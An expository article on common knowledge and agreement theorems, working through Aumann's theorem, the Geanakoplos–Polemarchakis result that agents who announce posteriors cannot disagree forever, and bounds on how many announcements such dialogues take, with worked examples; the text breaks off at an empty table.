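# How public announcements lead to common knowledge, and how many rounds it takes

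## States, partitions and what a public announcement does

A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone in the group knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. This is stronger than mutual knowledge, where each person knows the fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference with a class whose students all know that the instructor will be late, though each may think she is the only one who knows. When one student says aloud that the instructor will be late, nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but the lateness becomes common knowledge because every student heard the remark and knows that the others heard it too.

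Several people with different private information may repeatedly announce something that depends on it, such as a probability or "I don't know". The listeners infer something from each announcement about what the speaker has learned. This may change what they announce next, and the first speaker then learns from those announcements. If there are only finitely many possibilities, this process ends, and it is then common knowledge what everyone will go on saying. The number of announcements needed varies widely, and with infinitely many possibilities there may be no finite number that is enough.

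Morris Friedell gave the first mathematical analysis of common knowledge in a 1967 technical report, and the philosopher David Lewis gave the first full philosophical account in his book *Convention* (1969). Most work on announcements, though, descends from *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), a four-page article by the economist Robert Aumann. John Geanakoplos and Herakles Polemarchakis, who later extended it to conversations, came across the article in the summer of 1977. In *Rational Dialogues* (2023), they recall that neither they nor their adviser, Kenneth Arrow, could believe it.

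### The model

An envelope holds a card with a number from 1 to 4, all equally likely. Alice privately learns whether the number is in the lower half (1 or 2) or the upper half (3 or 4). Bob privately learns whether it is 4. Each knows which question the other got an answer to, but is not told the answer. The number is in fact 1. This is Aumann's example, with an envelope added and numbers in place of his Greek letters.

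Each of the four numbers is a *state*, a complete description of how things might be. Exactly one state is true. An *event* is a set of states, so "the number is a perfect square" is the event {1, 4}. An *information partition* represents what an agent has learned by dividing all the states into non-overlapping *cells*. The agent learns which cell contains the true state and nothing more.

- Alice's partition: {1, 2}, {3, 4}
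- Bob's partition: {1, 2, 3}, {4}

An agent knows an event when the agent's cell lies entirely inside that event. If the envelope contains a 1, Alice knows that the number is below 3, while Bob knows only that it is below 4.

The model assumes that Alice knows Bob's partition and Bob knows Alice's. Aumann argued that this assumption loses no generality, because a full description of a state already includes how each person gets information. Liang (2022) shows how this works in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*. If Alice is unsure whether anyone has told Bob anything, the modeller splits every state into two versions, one in which Bob has the information and one in which he lacks it, and puts both versions in the same cell of Alice's partition.

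### Two ways to say "common knowledge"

If Alice and Bob told each other everything they knew, both would have the *join* of their partitions, here {1, 2}, {3}, {4}. The *meet* is the finest partition that both agents' partitions refine, so each of its cells is a union of Alice's cells and also a union of Bob's.

Liang pictures an ant that starts at the true state. It can walk anywhere within a cell, and at any state it can switch from one agent's partition to the other's. The states it can reach make up the true state's cell of the meet. Starting from 1, the ant can reach 2 and 3 through Bob's cell, and from 3 it can reach 4 through Alice's. The meet therefore has only one cell, {1, 2, 3, 4}.

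Aumann defined an event as common knowledge when it contains the true state's cell of the meet. He then showed that this is the same as the endless chain of "everyone knows that everyone knows". His argument follows the ant:

1. "Alice knows E" means that E contains Alice's cell.
2. "Alice knows that Bob knows E" means that E contains every cell of Bob's that overlaps Alice's cell, since for all she can tell any of these may be his.
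3. "Alice knows that Bob knows that Alice knows E" means that E contains, in addition, every cell of Alice's that overlaps one of those.

Each further "knows that" allows the ant one more jump. All the sentences in the chain, including those that begin with Bob, are true exactly when E contains every state the ant can reach in any number of jumps. The set of reachable states is a cell of the meet, because it is the smallest set that contains the true state and the whole of every cell it overlaps.

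The chain can break early. For example, both agents know the true event "the number is below 4". Alice knows it when the number is 1 or 2, and Bob knows it when the number is 1, 2 or 3, so both know it only when the number is 1 or 2. But Bob cannot tell 1 or 2 from 3, so he never knows that both of them know it, and the chain breaks at the second step. The only event that is common knowledge is the trivial one, that the card carries one of the four numbers.

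A third, equivalent definition is the most useful for thinking about announcements. *Common $p$-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (2025) uses the term *self-evident* for an event that every agent knows at each of its states. An event is common knowledge when some true, self-evident event implies it. A remark creates such a self-evident event when everyone hears it and sees everyone else hear it.

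### Why common knowledge rules out disagreement

Before anyone told them anything, Alice and Bob both assigned probability 1/4 to each state. This is their *common prior*. An agent's *posterior* for an event is the event's probability under the prior, conditional on the agent's cell. For the event that the number is a square, Alice's posterior is 1/2 in both of her cells. Bob's is 1/3, but it would be 1 if the number were 4.

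So Alice and Bob disagree, and each knows it, because each can work out the other's posterior. Alice knows that Bob's cell is {1, 2, 3}, and Bob knows that Alice's posterior is 1/2 in either of her cells. But the disagreement is not common knowledge. Bob thinks the number may be 3. If it were, Alice would think it might be 4, and if it were 4, Bob's posterior would be 1. Bob therefore does not know that Alice knows his posterior.

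By Aumann's theorem this gap must always exist. If two agents have a common prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then the posteriors are equal. To prove it, let M be the true state's cell of the meet, and let Alice's cells inside M be C₁, C₂ and so on, each with positive prior probability. If it is common knowledge that Alice's posterior for the event A is q, then her posterior must be q in every one of these cells. The probability of A given M is an average of Alice's posteriors, weighted by the sizes of the cells:

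$$P(A \mid M) = \sum_j \frac{P(C_j)}{P(M)}\, P(A \mid C_j) = q.$$

M is also a union of Bob's cells. If it is common knowledge that his posterior is r, the same calculation with his cells gives P(A | M) = r. Both q and r equal P(A | M), so q = r. Aumann published the result "with some diffidence", since it is mathematically trivial once the definitions are in place.

This proof relies little on probability. It requires the two agents to send the same message whenever they have the same information, which the common prior guarantees for posteriors. It also requires what decision theorists call the sure-thing property: if a message is right for each of several disjoint events, it is right for their union. If Alice sends message a in all her cells inside M, and Bob sends message b in all of his, then by this property both a and b are right for M. Since both agents would send the same message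 given the information M, a = b. Cave in 1983 and Bacharach in 1985 extended the theorem to any message that has the sure-thing property. *Agreeing on Decisions* (2013) states the extended version for groups of any size.

*Agreeing to Disagree*, a survey of this literature by Bonanno and Nehring (1997), retells a story that Aumann credited to Bacharach. Two detectives who trained at the same police school work separately on one murder. The night before they must decide, they meet in the locker room and tell each other only whom they will arrest. Once their choices are common knowledge, they arrest the same person, though neither knows the other's clues. We would expect a sensible detective to satisfy the sure-thing property. If she would arrest the butler whatever the blood type of a stain, she does not need to send the stain to the laboratory.

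Many kinds of message qualify. *Learning to agree over large state spaces* (Crescenzi, 2022) lists the choice that maximises expected utility and the choice with the best worst case. Announcing either "I know the state, and it is k" or "I do not know the state" also qualifies. Choices can fail to qualify when they are made by weighing the best case against the worst, or by people who dislike unknown odds.

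Moses and Nachum objected in 1990 that the property is harder to satisfy than the blood-stain story suggests. Their counterexample, which Bonanno and Nehring report, has three suspects, A, B and C. A detective who knows the culprit indicts him. A detective who has cleared exactly one suspect arrests whichever of the other two comes first in the alphabet, and one who has cleared nobody makes no arrest. Columbo has cleared C, so he plans to arrest A. Maigret has no clues, so he plans no arrest. Columbo would have announced the same plan if he had cleared B, so hearing it doesn't let Maigret clear anyone, and the two detectives remain in open disagreement permanently.

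The rule seems to have the sure-thing property as long as a state records only who did it, but the property fails once a state also records whom Columbo has cleared. The rule prescribes arresting A given "Columbo has cleared B" and also given "Columbo has cleared C", but it prescribes no arrest given their union, which leaves all three suspects open. Moses and Nachum object that Columbo could never have that union as his information, because he would have to know that he had cleared B or C without knowing which. The theorem thus depends on what the rule prescribes in situations that cannot arise. The objection is fair for decision rules in general, but it does not apply to posteriors, because a prior fixes the probability of A given any event of positive probability, whether or not anyone could have exactly that event as information.

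The common prior is the more disputable assumption. Aumann remarked that people who respect each other's opinions do disagree heartily about probabilities, and that this might count against the idea that all differences in probability come from differences in information. He did not find this conclusive, since people may suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning. *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement* (2026) drops the common prior. It assumes only that agents with the same information hold the same probabilities, along with some conditions on how each agent treats what he or she is certain of. This is close to the like-mindedness in the detective story.

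### How much is common knowledge before anyone speaks

In the envelope example, nothing beyond the set-up is common knowledge at the start. To see how typical this is, Collevecchio and LiCalzi (2012), in *The probability of nontrivial common knowledge*, gave each agent a random partition and calculated the probability that the meet has more than one cell, so that some nontrivial event is common knowledge at some state. With three states there are five possible partitions, so two agents can have 25 combinations, and the meet has more than one cell in 10 of them. If all partitions are equally likely, this probability falls to zero as the number of states grows, for any number of agents.

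They also tried a more flexible scheme. For each agent, they put each of the n states at random into one of m boxes, and the non-empty boxes become the agent's cells. With a agents, the probability goes to one if (m/n) ln n stays above a, and to zero if it stays below 1/8. The change comes when the average cell holds roughly ln n states. The first limit holds because a state that is alone in its cell for every agent forms its own cell of the meet, and the expected number of such states, about n·e^(−an/m), grows without limit under the first condition. In simulations with two agents and 16 states, the probability was 0.996 with 16 boxes and 0.008 with 4.

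Even the high figure only measures how often the meet contains a small cell somewhere, and the true state may well lie outside that cell. With two agents and as many boxes as states, a particular state is alone in its box for both agents only about 14 per cent of the time. Agents with coarse private information will usually have to talk to create common knowledge.

### What an announcement does

Aumann's theorem assumes that the posteriors are already common knowledge. How they become common knowledge comes up only at the end of his article, in an example with a coin of unknown bias. Two people start with a uniform prior over the bias, and each privately tosses the coin once. One gets heads and puts the probability of heads on the next toss at 2/3. The other gets tails and puts it at 1/3. When they exchange these numbers, each can work out the other's toss, and both move to 1/2. Suppose instead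 that neither knows how often the other has tossed. Three heads in four tosses also give 2/3, so they can no longer infer each other's results from the first numbers alone, and they may have to exchange revised numbers several times.

The rule for drawing inferences is the same in every case. An *announcement* is one message by one agent that all agents hear, with everyone aware that all have heard it. The *public event* is the set of states not yet ruled out by what the agents have said in public, and at the start it contains every state. A *message function* fixes what an agent says in each cell. The agents follow it honestly, and it is common knowledge that they do. When someone speaks, everybody deletes from the public event each state in which the speaker would have said something else. Each agent's cells then shrink to the parts of them that remain. In symbols, if the public event is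 E, the message function is f, the speaker's cell at state ω is P(ω), and the speaker says m, the new public event is

$$E' = \{\omega \in E : f(P(\omega) \cap E) = m\}.$$

An announcement is *informative* if it removes at least one state. In the example below, the envelope contains a 1, and Alice and Bob take turns announcing their probability that the number is a square, starting with Alice.

| Announcement | Speaker | What the speaker would say in each remaining cell | Message | Public event afterwards |
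|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | 1/2 in {1, 2}; 1/2 in {3, 4} | 1/2 | {1, 2, 3, 4} |
| 2 | Bob | 1/3 in {1, 2, 3}; 1 in {4} | 1/3 | {1, 2, 3} |
| 3 | Alice | 1/2 in {1, 2}; 0 in {3} | 1/2 | {1, 2} |
| 4 | Bob | 1/2 in {1, 2} | 1/2 | {1, 2} |

Alice says 1/2 twice. Her first announcement is uninformative because she would have said 1/2 whatever the number was. Bob's announcement then rules out 4, which shrinks her cell {3, 4} to {3}, where she would now say 0. When she says 1/2 again, she therefore rules out 3 and changes Bob's mind, even though her own probability has not changed.

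Alice knows that {3, 4} is not her true cell, but Bob does not, and he interprets what she says by comparing it with what she would have said in the other cases. Both of them must therefore keep track of {3, 4}. Suppose they updated only the cell that holds the true state. Bob's announcement of 1/3 has no effect on {1, 2}, so he would still expect Alice to say 1/2 at 3 as well as at 1 and 2. He would learn nothing when she repeated 1/2, and the two would be stuck at 1/2 and 1/3. Crescenzi credits this point to Weyers, who argued in 1992 that fully rational agents revise their whole partition. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis build it into their version of the rule, in which the listener's cell shrinks at every state of the model, not just at the true one.

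### Three end points

Three outcomes of a conversation are easy to confuse: common knowledge of what each agent says, equality of what they say, and full pooling of their information. The dialogue in the table reaches all three. At the end, it is common knowledge that both agents say 1/2, and both have the cell {1, 2}, which is the cell of the join that contains the true state.

Suppose instead that the agents consider whether the number is 4, and the envelope still contains a 1. Both put the probability at 0 before either has spoken. Their posteriors are equal, but this is not common knowledge, since Bob cannot rule out that the number is 3, in which case Alice would say 1/2. Now Bob speaks first. His 0 removes 4 from the public event, which leaves Alice with the cells {1, 2} and {3}. She would say 0 in either cell, so her 0 removes nothing. It is now common knowledge that both say 0, but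 they have not pooled what they know, because Alice can tell 3 from 1 and 2 and Bob still cannot. If Alice had spoken first, both would still have said 0, but her 0 would have removed both 3 and 4, and Bob would have learned everything she knew.

In this example, pooling their information would not have changed the number they agree on, though in other cases it would. Crescenzi defines a partial consensus as agents sending the same message at the true state but not at every state, and a consensus as their sending the same message at every state. He proves that agents reach a consensus if and only if their messages are common knowledge whatever the true state is. The proof relies on the sure-thing property. Without that property, agents' messages can be common knowledge and still differ, as with Maigret and Columbo. Below, *consensus* means that all agents send the same message and that this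 is common knowledge.

Reaching consensus does not always bring people closer to the truth. If the card had been a 2, the table would have been the same, and Bob would have raised his probability of a square from 1/3 to 1/2 although 2 is not a square. Bonanno and Nehring give a larger example in which two scientists run different experiments and exchange probabilities until they agree. They start by assigning a false hypothesis a probability of 75 per cent and finish at 78 per cent.

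### Counting announcements and rounds

The length of a dialogue is the number of announcements up to and including the last informative one. The dialogue in the table has length three, although only two of its announcements are informative. Bob first announces his new probability in the fourth, but everyone can predict it after the third. If Bob speaks first, the length drops to two, because his announcement of 1/3 removes state 4 and Alice's announcement of 1/2 then removes state 3.

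In a *round*, every agent takes one turn, either one after another or all at once. The last informative announcement falls in the second round if Alice speaks first and in the first round if Bob does. If they speak at the same time, they say 1/2 and 1/3 in the first round, which removes state 4, and the same numbers in the second, which removes state 3. They first say the same number as each other in the third round. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis have one speaker per period, while Liang has both agents announce in each round, so a number of rounds is hard to interpret unless the speaking order is also given.

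A dialogue is over after a full round of uninformative announcements, but a single one is not enough, as Alice's first announcement of 1/2 shows. If every agent has spoken and the public event has not changed, each agent would have said the same thing in every remaining state and will say it again in the next round. Every informative announcement removes at least one state, so a dialogue over finitely many states must reach such a round. This argument is the core of the theorem that Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in 1982.

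## Two agents who repeat conflicting probabilities until one gives way

A bag holds eight cards: two with the number 1, two with the number 2, and one each with 3, 4, 5 and 6. Someone draws a card, and Ann and Bob want to know whether its number is odd. The states are the six numbers, with weights 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, and the event is {1, 3, 5}. Ann and Bob each learn something privately.

- Ann's partition: {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6}
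- Bob's partition: {1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5, 6}

The number is 5, so Ann puts the probability of an odd number at 1/2 and Bob puts it at 1/3. They take turns announcing their probabilities, starting with Bob.

| Announcement | Speaker | What the speaker would say in each remaining cell | Message | State removed | Public event afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bob | 1 in {1}; 1/3 in {2, 3}; 1/3 in {4, 5, 6} | 1/3 | 1 | {2, 3, 4, 5, 6} |
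| 2 | Ann | 0 in {2}; 1/2 in {3, 4}; 1/2 in {5, 6} | 1/2 | 2 | {3, 4, 5, 6} |
| 3 | Bob | 1 in {3}; 1/3 in {4, 5, 6} | 1/3 | 3 | {4, 5, 6} |
| 4 | Ann | 0 in {4}; 1/2 in {5, 6} | 1/2 | 4 | {5, 6} |
| 5 | Bob | 1/2 in {5, 6} | 1/2 | none | {5, 6} |

Bob's opening 1/3 removes state 1, because he would have been certain that the number was odd if it were 1. Ann's 1/2 then removes state 2, because with state 1 gone, she would have known that the number was 2 and said 0. Before Bob spoke, she would have said 1/2 in state 2, because she could not tell 2 from 1.

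When Bob repeats 1/3, he rules out state 3, because his cell {2, 3} has shrunk to {3} and he would now say 1 there. When Ann repeats 1/2, she rules out state 4, because her cell {3, 4} has shrunk to {4} and she would now say 0 there. That leaves Bob with {5, 6}, so he changes his probability to 1/2.

Only the fourth announcement gives either of them new information about the card. Bob knew from the start that the number was at least 4, and Ann knew that it was at least 5, so the first three announcements remove states that both had already ruled out. The listener could have predicted each of them. Bob still needs them, because he would have learned nothing if Ann had said 1/2 at the outset. She would also have said 1/2 if the number were 4.

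The early announcements change what Ann and Bob know about each other. Bob thinks the number may be 4. If it were, Ann would think it might be 3. If it were 3, Bob would think it might be 2, and if it were 2, Ann would think it might be 1. Liang's ant takes this path from state 5 to state 1, and each informative announcement removes the state at the far end. Bob learns something about the card only when the path is so short that the next state removed is one he considers possible.

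The announcements rule out the same four states in the same order whether Bob speaks first, Ann speaks first, or both speak at the same time. If Ann speaks first, her opening 1/2 removes nothing, since she would say 1/2 in all three of her cells, and the dialogue then continues as in the table. If they speak at the same time, each round removes one state, so the last informative announcement comes in the fourth round, compared with the second when they take turns and Bob starts.

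### Making the standoff longer

The agents repeat their conflicting probabilities for longer if we put two new states in front of the others and renumber. There are now eight states, with weights 4, 4, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The event is still that the number is odd, and the true state is 7.

- Ann's partition: {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6}, {7, 8}
- Bob's partition: {1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5}, {6, 7, 8}

Ann's probability is 1/2 in every cell because the two states of each pair have equal weight. Bob's is 1/3 in {2, 3} and in {4, 5} because the even number has twice the weight of the odd one. His opening 1/3 rules out state 1, and Ann's reply of 1/2 rules out state 2. The remaining states form the six-state example with every number raised by two, so the dialogue continues as it did there. The full sequence of announcements is 1/3, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 1/2.

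Each further pair has the same effect if its two states have twice the weight of the states in the pair behind it. With 100 pairs, Bob says 1/3 and Ann says 1/2 ninety-nine times each, and then Bob says 1/2.

But such long dialogues are improbable in this family of examples. The front pair always has half the total weight, and if the number comes from that pair, the dialogue has at most two informative announcements. The next pair has half of what is left, and so on. With 100 pairs, the probability of a dialogue with all 198 informative announcements is 3 in 2¹⁰⁰. The average number of informative announcements over all states stays below 3.5 however many pairs there are.

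The standoff also requires Bob's probability to be exactly 1/3 in several of his cells and Ann's to be exactly 1/2 in several of hers. Otherwise, a single announcement would reveal the speaker's cell.

### The theorem

In *We Can't Disagree Forever*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) proved that two agents with a common prior and finite partitions will reach the same posterior if they keep telling each other their posteriors, though they may base it on quite different information. For any number n, the two economists also constructed a dialogue of n steps in which the agents repeat the same conflicting posteriors until the last step. They found such cases exceptional, since one step is enough for almost every prior.

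In their 2023 account, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis write the pattern of the standoff as c, d, c, d, …, c, d, c, c. One agent holds on to c and the other to d, until the second suddenly adopts c. The card example has this form when Ann speaks first, with c = 1/2 and d = 1/3. They count a dialogue as terminated at a given time if neither agent changes his or her mind *thereafter*. The last word is important, because for most of a standoff nobody changes their mind either. (The same account shows that almost any finite list of probabilities could be the start of such a dialogue.)

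Each agent in such a dialogue treats the other's number as evidence about what the other has seen. A LessWrong review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* warns against picturing this as bargaining, in which one side bids 10 per cent, the other bids 90, and they haggle until they meet. Bob moves straight to 1/2 because of what he infers from Ann's number, not because she is stubborn.

The review has an example in which haggling would achieve nothing at all. A coin is equally likely to have a 90 per cent bias towards heads or a 90 per cent bias towards tails. It will land twice, and Abigail and Benjamin each see one of the two flips, picked at random for each of them separately. Each knows which flip he or she saw, but not which one the other saw. Both see heads, so both think it 90 per cent likely that the coin favours heads. When Abigail announces this, Benjamin infers that she saw heads too.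 She may have seen the same flip, in which case he has learned nothing about the coin, or she may have seen the other one, in which case there are two heads. Taking both possibilities into account, he moves to about 94 per cent:

$$\frac{\tfrac12(0.9) + \tfrac12(0.9)^2}{\tfrac12(0.9) + \tfrac12(0.9)^2 + \tfrac12(0.1) + \tfrac12(0.1)^2} = \frac{0.855}{0.910} \approx 0.940.$$

Abigail adopts his probability after he announces it. They started with the same probability and ended with a higher one because their first agreement was not common knowledge.

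### Why the dialogue ends

The number of states already limits the number of informative announcements, but the number of cells gives a much better bound.

What a speaker says depends only on what is left of the speaker's cell, so it is the same at every state in that remainder. An announcement therefore keeps the remainder as a whole or removes it as a whole. If the announcement is informative, it removes the remainder of at least one of the speaker's cells. It never removes the speaker's true cell. An agent with n₁ cells can therefore make at most n₁ − 1 informative announcements, and an agent with n₂ cells at most n₂ − 1. Together they make at most

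$$(n_1 - 1) + (n_2 - 1) = n_1 + n_2 - 2.$$

Ann and Bob have three cells each, so the bound is four informative announcements, and they reach it. Bob removes {1}, Ann removes what is left of {1, 2}, Bob removes what is left of {2, 3}, and Ann removes what is left of {3, 4}. The longer versions also reach the bound. With n pairs of states, each agent has n cells, and together they make 2n − 2 informative announcements. Therefore, no better bound that depends only on n₁ + n₂ is possible.

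Most dialogues end before reaching this limit, because one announcement may remove several cells. In an example from Liang, Bob and Carly discuss a number from 1 to 9, each equally likely. Bob's cells are {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9}. Carly's are {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {9}. The event is {3, 4}, and the actual number is 1.

Suppose they take turns and Bob starts. He announces 1/3, which rules out states 7, 8 and 9, where he would have said 0. Carly announces 1/2, which rules out 5 and 6. Bob repeats 1/3, which rules out 4, where he would now be certain of the event, and Carly lowers her probability from 1/2 to 1/3. Three announcements are informative, although the bound allows four, because Bob's first announcement ruled out Carly's cell {9} along with his own cell {7, 8, 9}, leaving her one fewer cell to rule out.

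### Why they end in agreement

Once a full round of announcements rules out no possibilities, the probability each agent will keep announcing is common knowledge. By Aumann's theorem, the two probabilities must then be equal.

Suppose a third person, Cass, overhears Ann and Bob. She has the same prior but no private information, so her probability is always the prior probability of an odd number given the public event. After Bob says 1/3, the public event consists of cells of Bob's partition, in each of which the probability of an odd number is 1/3. The probability given the whole public event is a weighted average of the cells' probabilities, so it is also 1/3, and Cass adopts Bob's number. She adopts Ann's number after Ann speaks, for the same reason. Her probabilities after the successive announcements are 1/3, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 1/2.

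Once announcements stop removing anything from the public event, Cass's probability stays fixed. It equals Ann's number whenever Ann has just spoken and Bob's whenever Bob has just spoken, so Ann and Bob must be announcing the same probability.

While Ann and Bob repeat 1/2 and 1/3, Cass changes her mind after every announcement. A listener who knows the partitions can therefore tell that the dialogue is making progress.

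### One uninformative announcement is enough

The bound of n₁ + n₂ − 2 is sometimes much higher than needed. When two agents take turns, the dialogue is over as soon as any announcement after the first is uninformative.

The reason is that speakers learn nothing from their own announcements. When Bob says 1/3, he removes some of his cells and leaves the others exactly as they were. In symbols, if the public event shrinks from E to E′ when Bob speaks, and his cell at ω is P(ω), then

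$$P(\omega) \cap E' = P(\omega) \cap E \quad \text{for every } \omega \in E'.$$

Immediately after saying 1/3, he would therefore say 1/3 again at every remaining state. Only Ann can change this, by removing part of one of his cells. If her reply removes nothing, his next announcement is already known and removes nothing either. The public event is then unchanged, so Ann repeats her reply and no later announcement removes anything. The model in the 2023 account of Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis has the same feature, since each opinion refines the listener's partition but not the speaker's.

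The argument does not cover the opening announcement, because nobody has spoken before it. If Ann opens the card dialogue, her uninformative 1/2 comes before four informative announcements. In general, a dialogue can open with one uninformative announcement and continue with up to n₁ + n₂ − 2 informative ones, so its length is at most n₁ + n₂ − 1. This explains why Liang gives the 1982 bound as fewer than n₁ + n₂ steps. The card dialogue reaches this maximum too, with length five when Ann starts.

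Since one uninformative reply ends the dialogue, the informative announcements come one directly after another, with Ann and Bob alternating. Neither can make more than one informative announcement in excess of the other's total. If the agent with fewer cells has k of them, that agent makes at most k − 1 informative announcements, and the other makes at most k. The total is therefore at most

$$(k - 1) + k = 2k - 1.$$

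When both agents' partitions have k cells, the earlier bound is 2k − 2, one lower than 2k − 1. When the partitions differ in size, 2k − 1 is no higher than the earlier bound and can be much lower.

Suppose that Ann has 2 cells and Bob has 1,000. The number of cells alone would allow up to 1,000 informative announcements, but Ann and Bob alternate, so at most three can be informative. One example with three has states 1, 2, 3 and 4, with weights 2, 1, 2 and 1, and 998 more states of any positive weight. The event contains 2 and 4 but not 1 or 3, and it may contain any of the additional states. The true state is 4.

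- Ann's partition: {2, 3, 4}, and one cell with all the other states
- Bob's partition: {1, 2}, {3, 4}, and a separate cell for each of the 998 additional states

Bob first says 1/3. In each of the additional states he would have known whether the event was true and said 0 or 1, so his announcement removes all 998 at once. Ann says 1/2, which removes state 1, where she would have said 0. Bob says 1/3 again, which removes state 2, where he would now say 1. Ann is left with {3, 4} and changes to 1/3. Bob's detailed information does not prolong the dialogue, because Ann has only one cell to remove and Bob can say something new only before and after she removes it.

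### Infinitely many states and more speakers

None of these counts depends on the number of states. Suppose the unknown is tomorrow's noon temperature, which can be any real number. Ann's forecast places it in one of three bands, and Bob's places it in one of four. They can make at most five informative announcements about whether it will rise above 18.3 degrees.

Their dialogue has, in effect, only finitely many states. If two temperatures lie in the same band for Ann and in the same band for Bob, no announcement by either of them can separate the two. The modeller can therefore merge the temperatures in each cell of the join into at most two states, one inside the event and one outside it. If the two partitions have n₁ and n₂ cells, this leaves at most 2n₁n₂ states. The posteriors are well defined throughout the dialogue if every combination of bands that can occur has positive prior probability.

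Descriptions of the 1982 theorem differ on this point. Its abstract requires finite partitions, the authors' later account mentions a finite set of states, and *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) describes it as a result for discrete probability spaces. Finite partitions are enough for the proof above.

When two agents take turns, only one partition has to be finite. The bound of 2k − 1 depends only on k, the smaller number of cells, so the larger number may be infinite. In the example with 2 cells against 1,000, adding infinitely many states with a finite total weight would make no difference, because Bob would still eliminate them all with his first announcement of 1/3.

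With more than two agents, each agent still removes at least one of his or her own cells with every informative announcement and never removes the true one. For m agents with n₁, n₂, …, nₘ cells, the number of informative announcements is therefore at most

$$(n_1 - 1) + (n_2 - 1) + \dots + (n_m - 1) = n_1 + n_2 + \dots + n_m - m.$$

This holds for any speaking order, but a single uninformative announcement no longer ends the dialogue. Suppose Cass joins in and they speak in the order Bob, Cass, Ann. Cass has only one cell, so her announcements never remove any states. After she repeats Bob's 1/3, Ann's announcement of 1/2 still removes state 2.

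If m agents speak in a fixed order, m − 1 uninformative announcements in a row are enough to end the dialogue, provided someone has spoken before them. The agent who spoke just before this run would say the same thing at every remaining state, and so would each of the others, because their announcements ruled out no states. If at most K announcements can be informative, the last informative one comes no later than announcement K(m − 1) + 1. Three agents with three cells each can make up to six informative announcements, all within the first 13.

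The bound that ignores the largest partition also has a version for larger groups. After speaking, an agent has nothing new to say until someone else makes an informative announcement. The agent with the most cells can therefore make at most one more informative announcement than all the others together. If the others' partitions are finite, the dialogue ends even if this agent has infinitely many cells.

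### What the common prior is needed for

The argument for termination uses only the fact that each agent's announcement depends on what is left of their cell, in a way everyone knows. It doesn't rely on a common prior, so the same bounds would hold if Ann and Bob started from different priors, as long as each knew the other's. They could also announce something other than probabilities. Crescenzi drops the prior altogether and studies abstract messages sent by any number of agents. In that setting, like-mindedness and the sure-thing property ensure that the agents end up agreeing, as a common prior does when they announce posteriors.

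Agreement, however, is not guaranteed without a common prior. Cass could adopt each speaker's number in turn because she shared both speakers' prior. If Ann and Bob have different priors, she can share at most one of them. An onlooker with Ann's prior and an onlooker with Bob's may then draw different conclusions from the same public event, and the difference is permanent if no announcement can shrink that event further.

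*No Trade Under Verifiable Information* (Galanis, 2025) gives an example in which the agents announce the expected value of an asset, whose payoff depends on the state, instead of a probability. With a common prior, the convergence theorem also holds for expected values, an extension that Bonanno and Nehring credit to Sebenius and Geanakoplos in 1983. In Galanis's example, however, Ann and Bob have different priors.

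| State | Payoff | Ann's prior | Bob's prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| 2 | −1 | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| 3 | −1 | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| 5 | 5 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

- Ann's partition: {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5}
- Bob's partition: {1, 3}, {2, 4, 5}

(The table corrects a misprint in Ann's prior, and Galanis's text also swaps the two final announcements.)

Suppose the true state is 1 and Ann speaks first. Her expected value in the cell {1, 2} is

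$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{12}(1) + \tfrac16(-1)}{\tfrac{1}{12} + \tfrac16} = -\tfrac13.$$

She would also say −1/3 in {3, 4}, but she would say 5 in {5}, so her announcement rules out state 5. Bob's cells are now {1, 3} and {2, 4}. He gives the states with value 1 twice the probability of those with value −1, so he says 1/3 in either cell, which rules out no states. The dialogue ends after one informative announcement, with Ann's −1/3 and Bob's 1/3 both common knowledge.

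Bob would now buy the asset from Ann at a price of zero, and she would sell it. Each knows that the other expects to profit, but this gives neither a reason to reconsider. If they pooled their information, they would know that the state is 1, the only state in both Ann's {1, 2} and Bob's {1, 3}. Ann would then see that the asset pays 1 and would refuse to sell it for nothing.

Aumann's averaging argument still works for each of them separately. Ann's expected value given the whole public event {1, 2, 3, 4} is −1/3 under her prior, and Bob's is 1/3 under his. Only the last step fails, because it requires the two averages to be equal.

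Galanis lets Ann speak first, and the outcome depends on it. If Bob starts, he says 1/3 in {1, 3}, but in {2, 4, 5} he would say

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{12}(-1) + \tfrac16(1) + \tfrac12(5)}{\tfrac{1}{12} + \tfrac16 + \tfrac12} = \tfrac{31}{9}.$$

Bob's 1/3 therefore rules out states 2, 4 and 5. Ann is left with the cells {1} and {3}, so she knows the state and says 1, and Bob agrees. The same happens whichever state is true. Ann learns Bob's cell from his first number and then knows the payoff, and Bob accepts her figure. Agents with a common prior agree whatever the speaking order, though the order can affect how long their dialogue lasts and how much they learn. If their priors differ, the order can determine whether they agree.

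Galanis also shows when agents cannot disagree, whatever their priors. Suppose the payoff is still uncertain given the public event, and some agent would know in one remaining state that it lies above a certain threshold and in another that it lies below it. The agent's expected values in these two states must differ under any prior, so the agent would say different things in them and the dialogue cannot be over. If some agent would have such a threshold whenever a dialogue ended with the payoff uncertain, every dialogue must end with the payoff settled and everyone agreeing on it. Conversely, if every state has a different payoff and no agent has such a threshold, there are priors under which the agents' disagreement is common knowledge.

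A lasting disagreement is possible even if the condition holds at the start. In the example, Ann can initially distinguish payoffs above 2 from payoffs below 2, because she knows when the state is 5. Her announcement of −1/3 rules out state 5, which removes the only threshold that would have prevented a lasting disagreement.

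## A conversation whose transcript does not show how close it is to ending

A listener who hears Ann and Bob give different probabilities knows that they have not finished, because agents with a common prior end in agreement. If they give the same probability, the listener cannot tell whether they have finished.

A raffle has 176 tickets. Each has a row number and a column number, and each either wins or loses. Someone draws a ticket at random. Ann learns its row and Bob learns its column.

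| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
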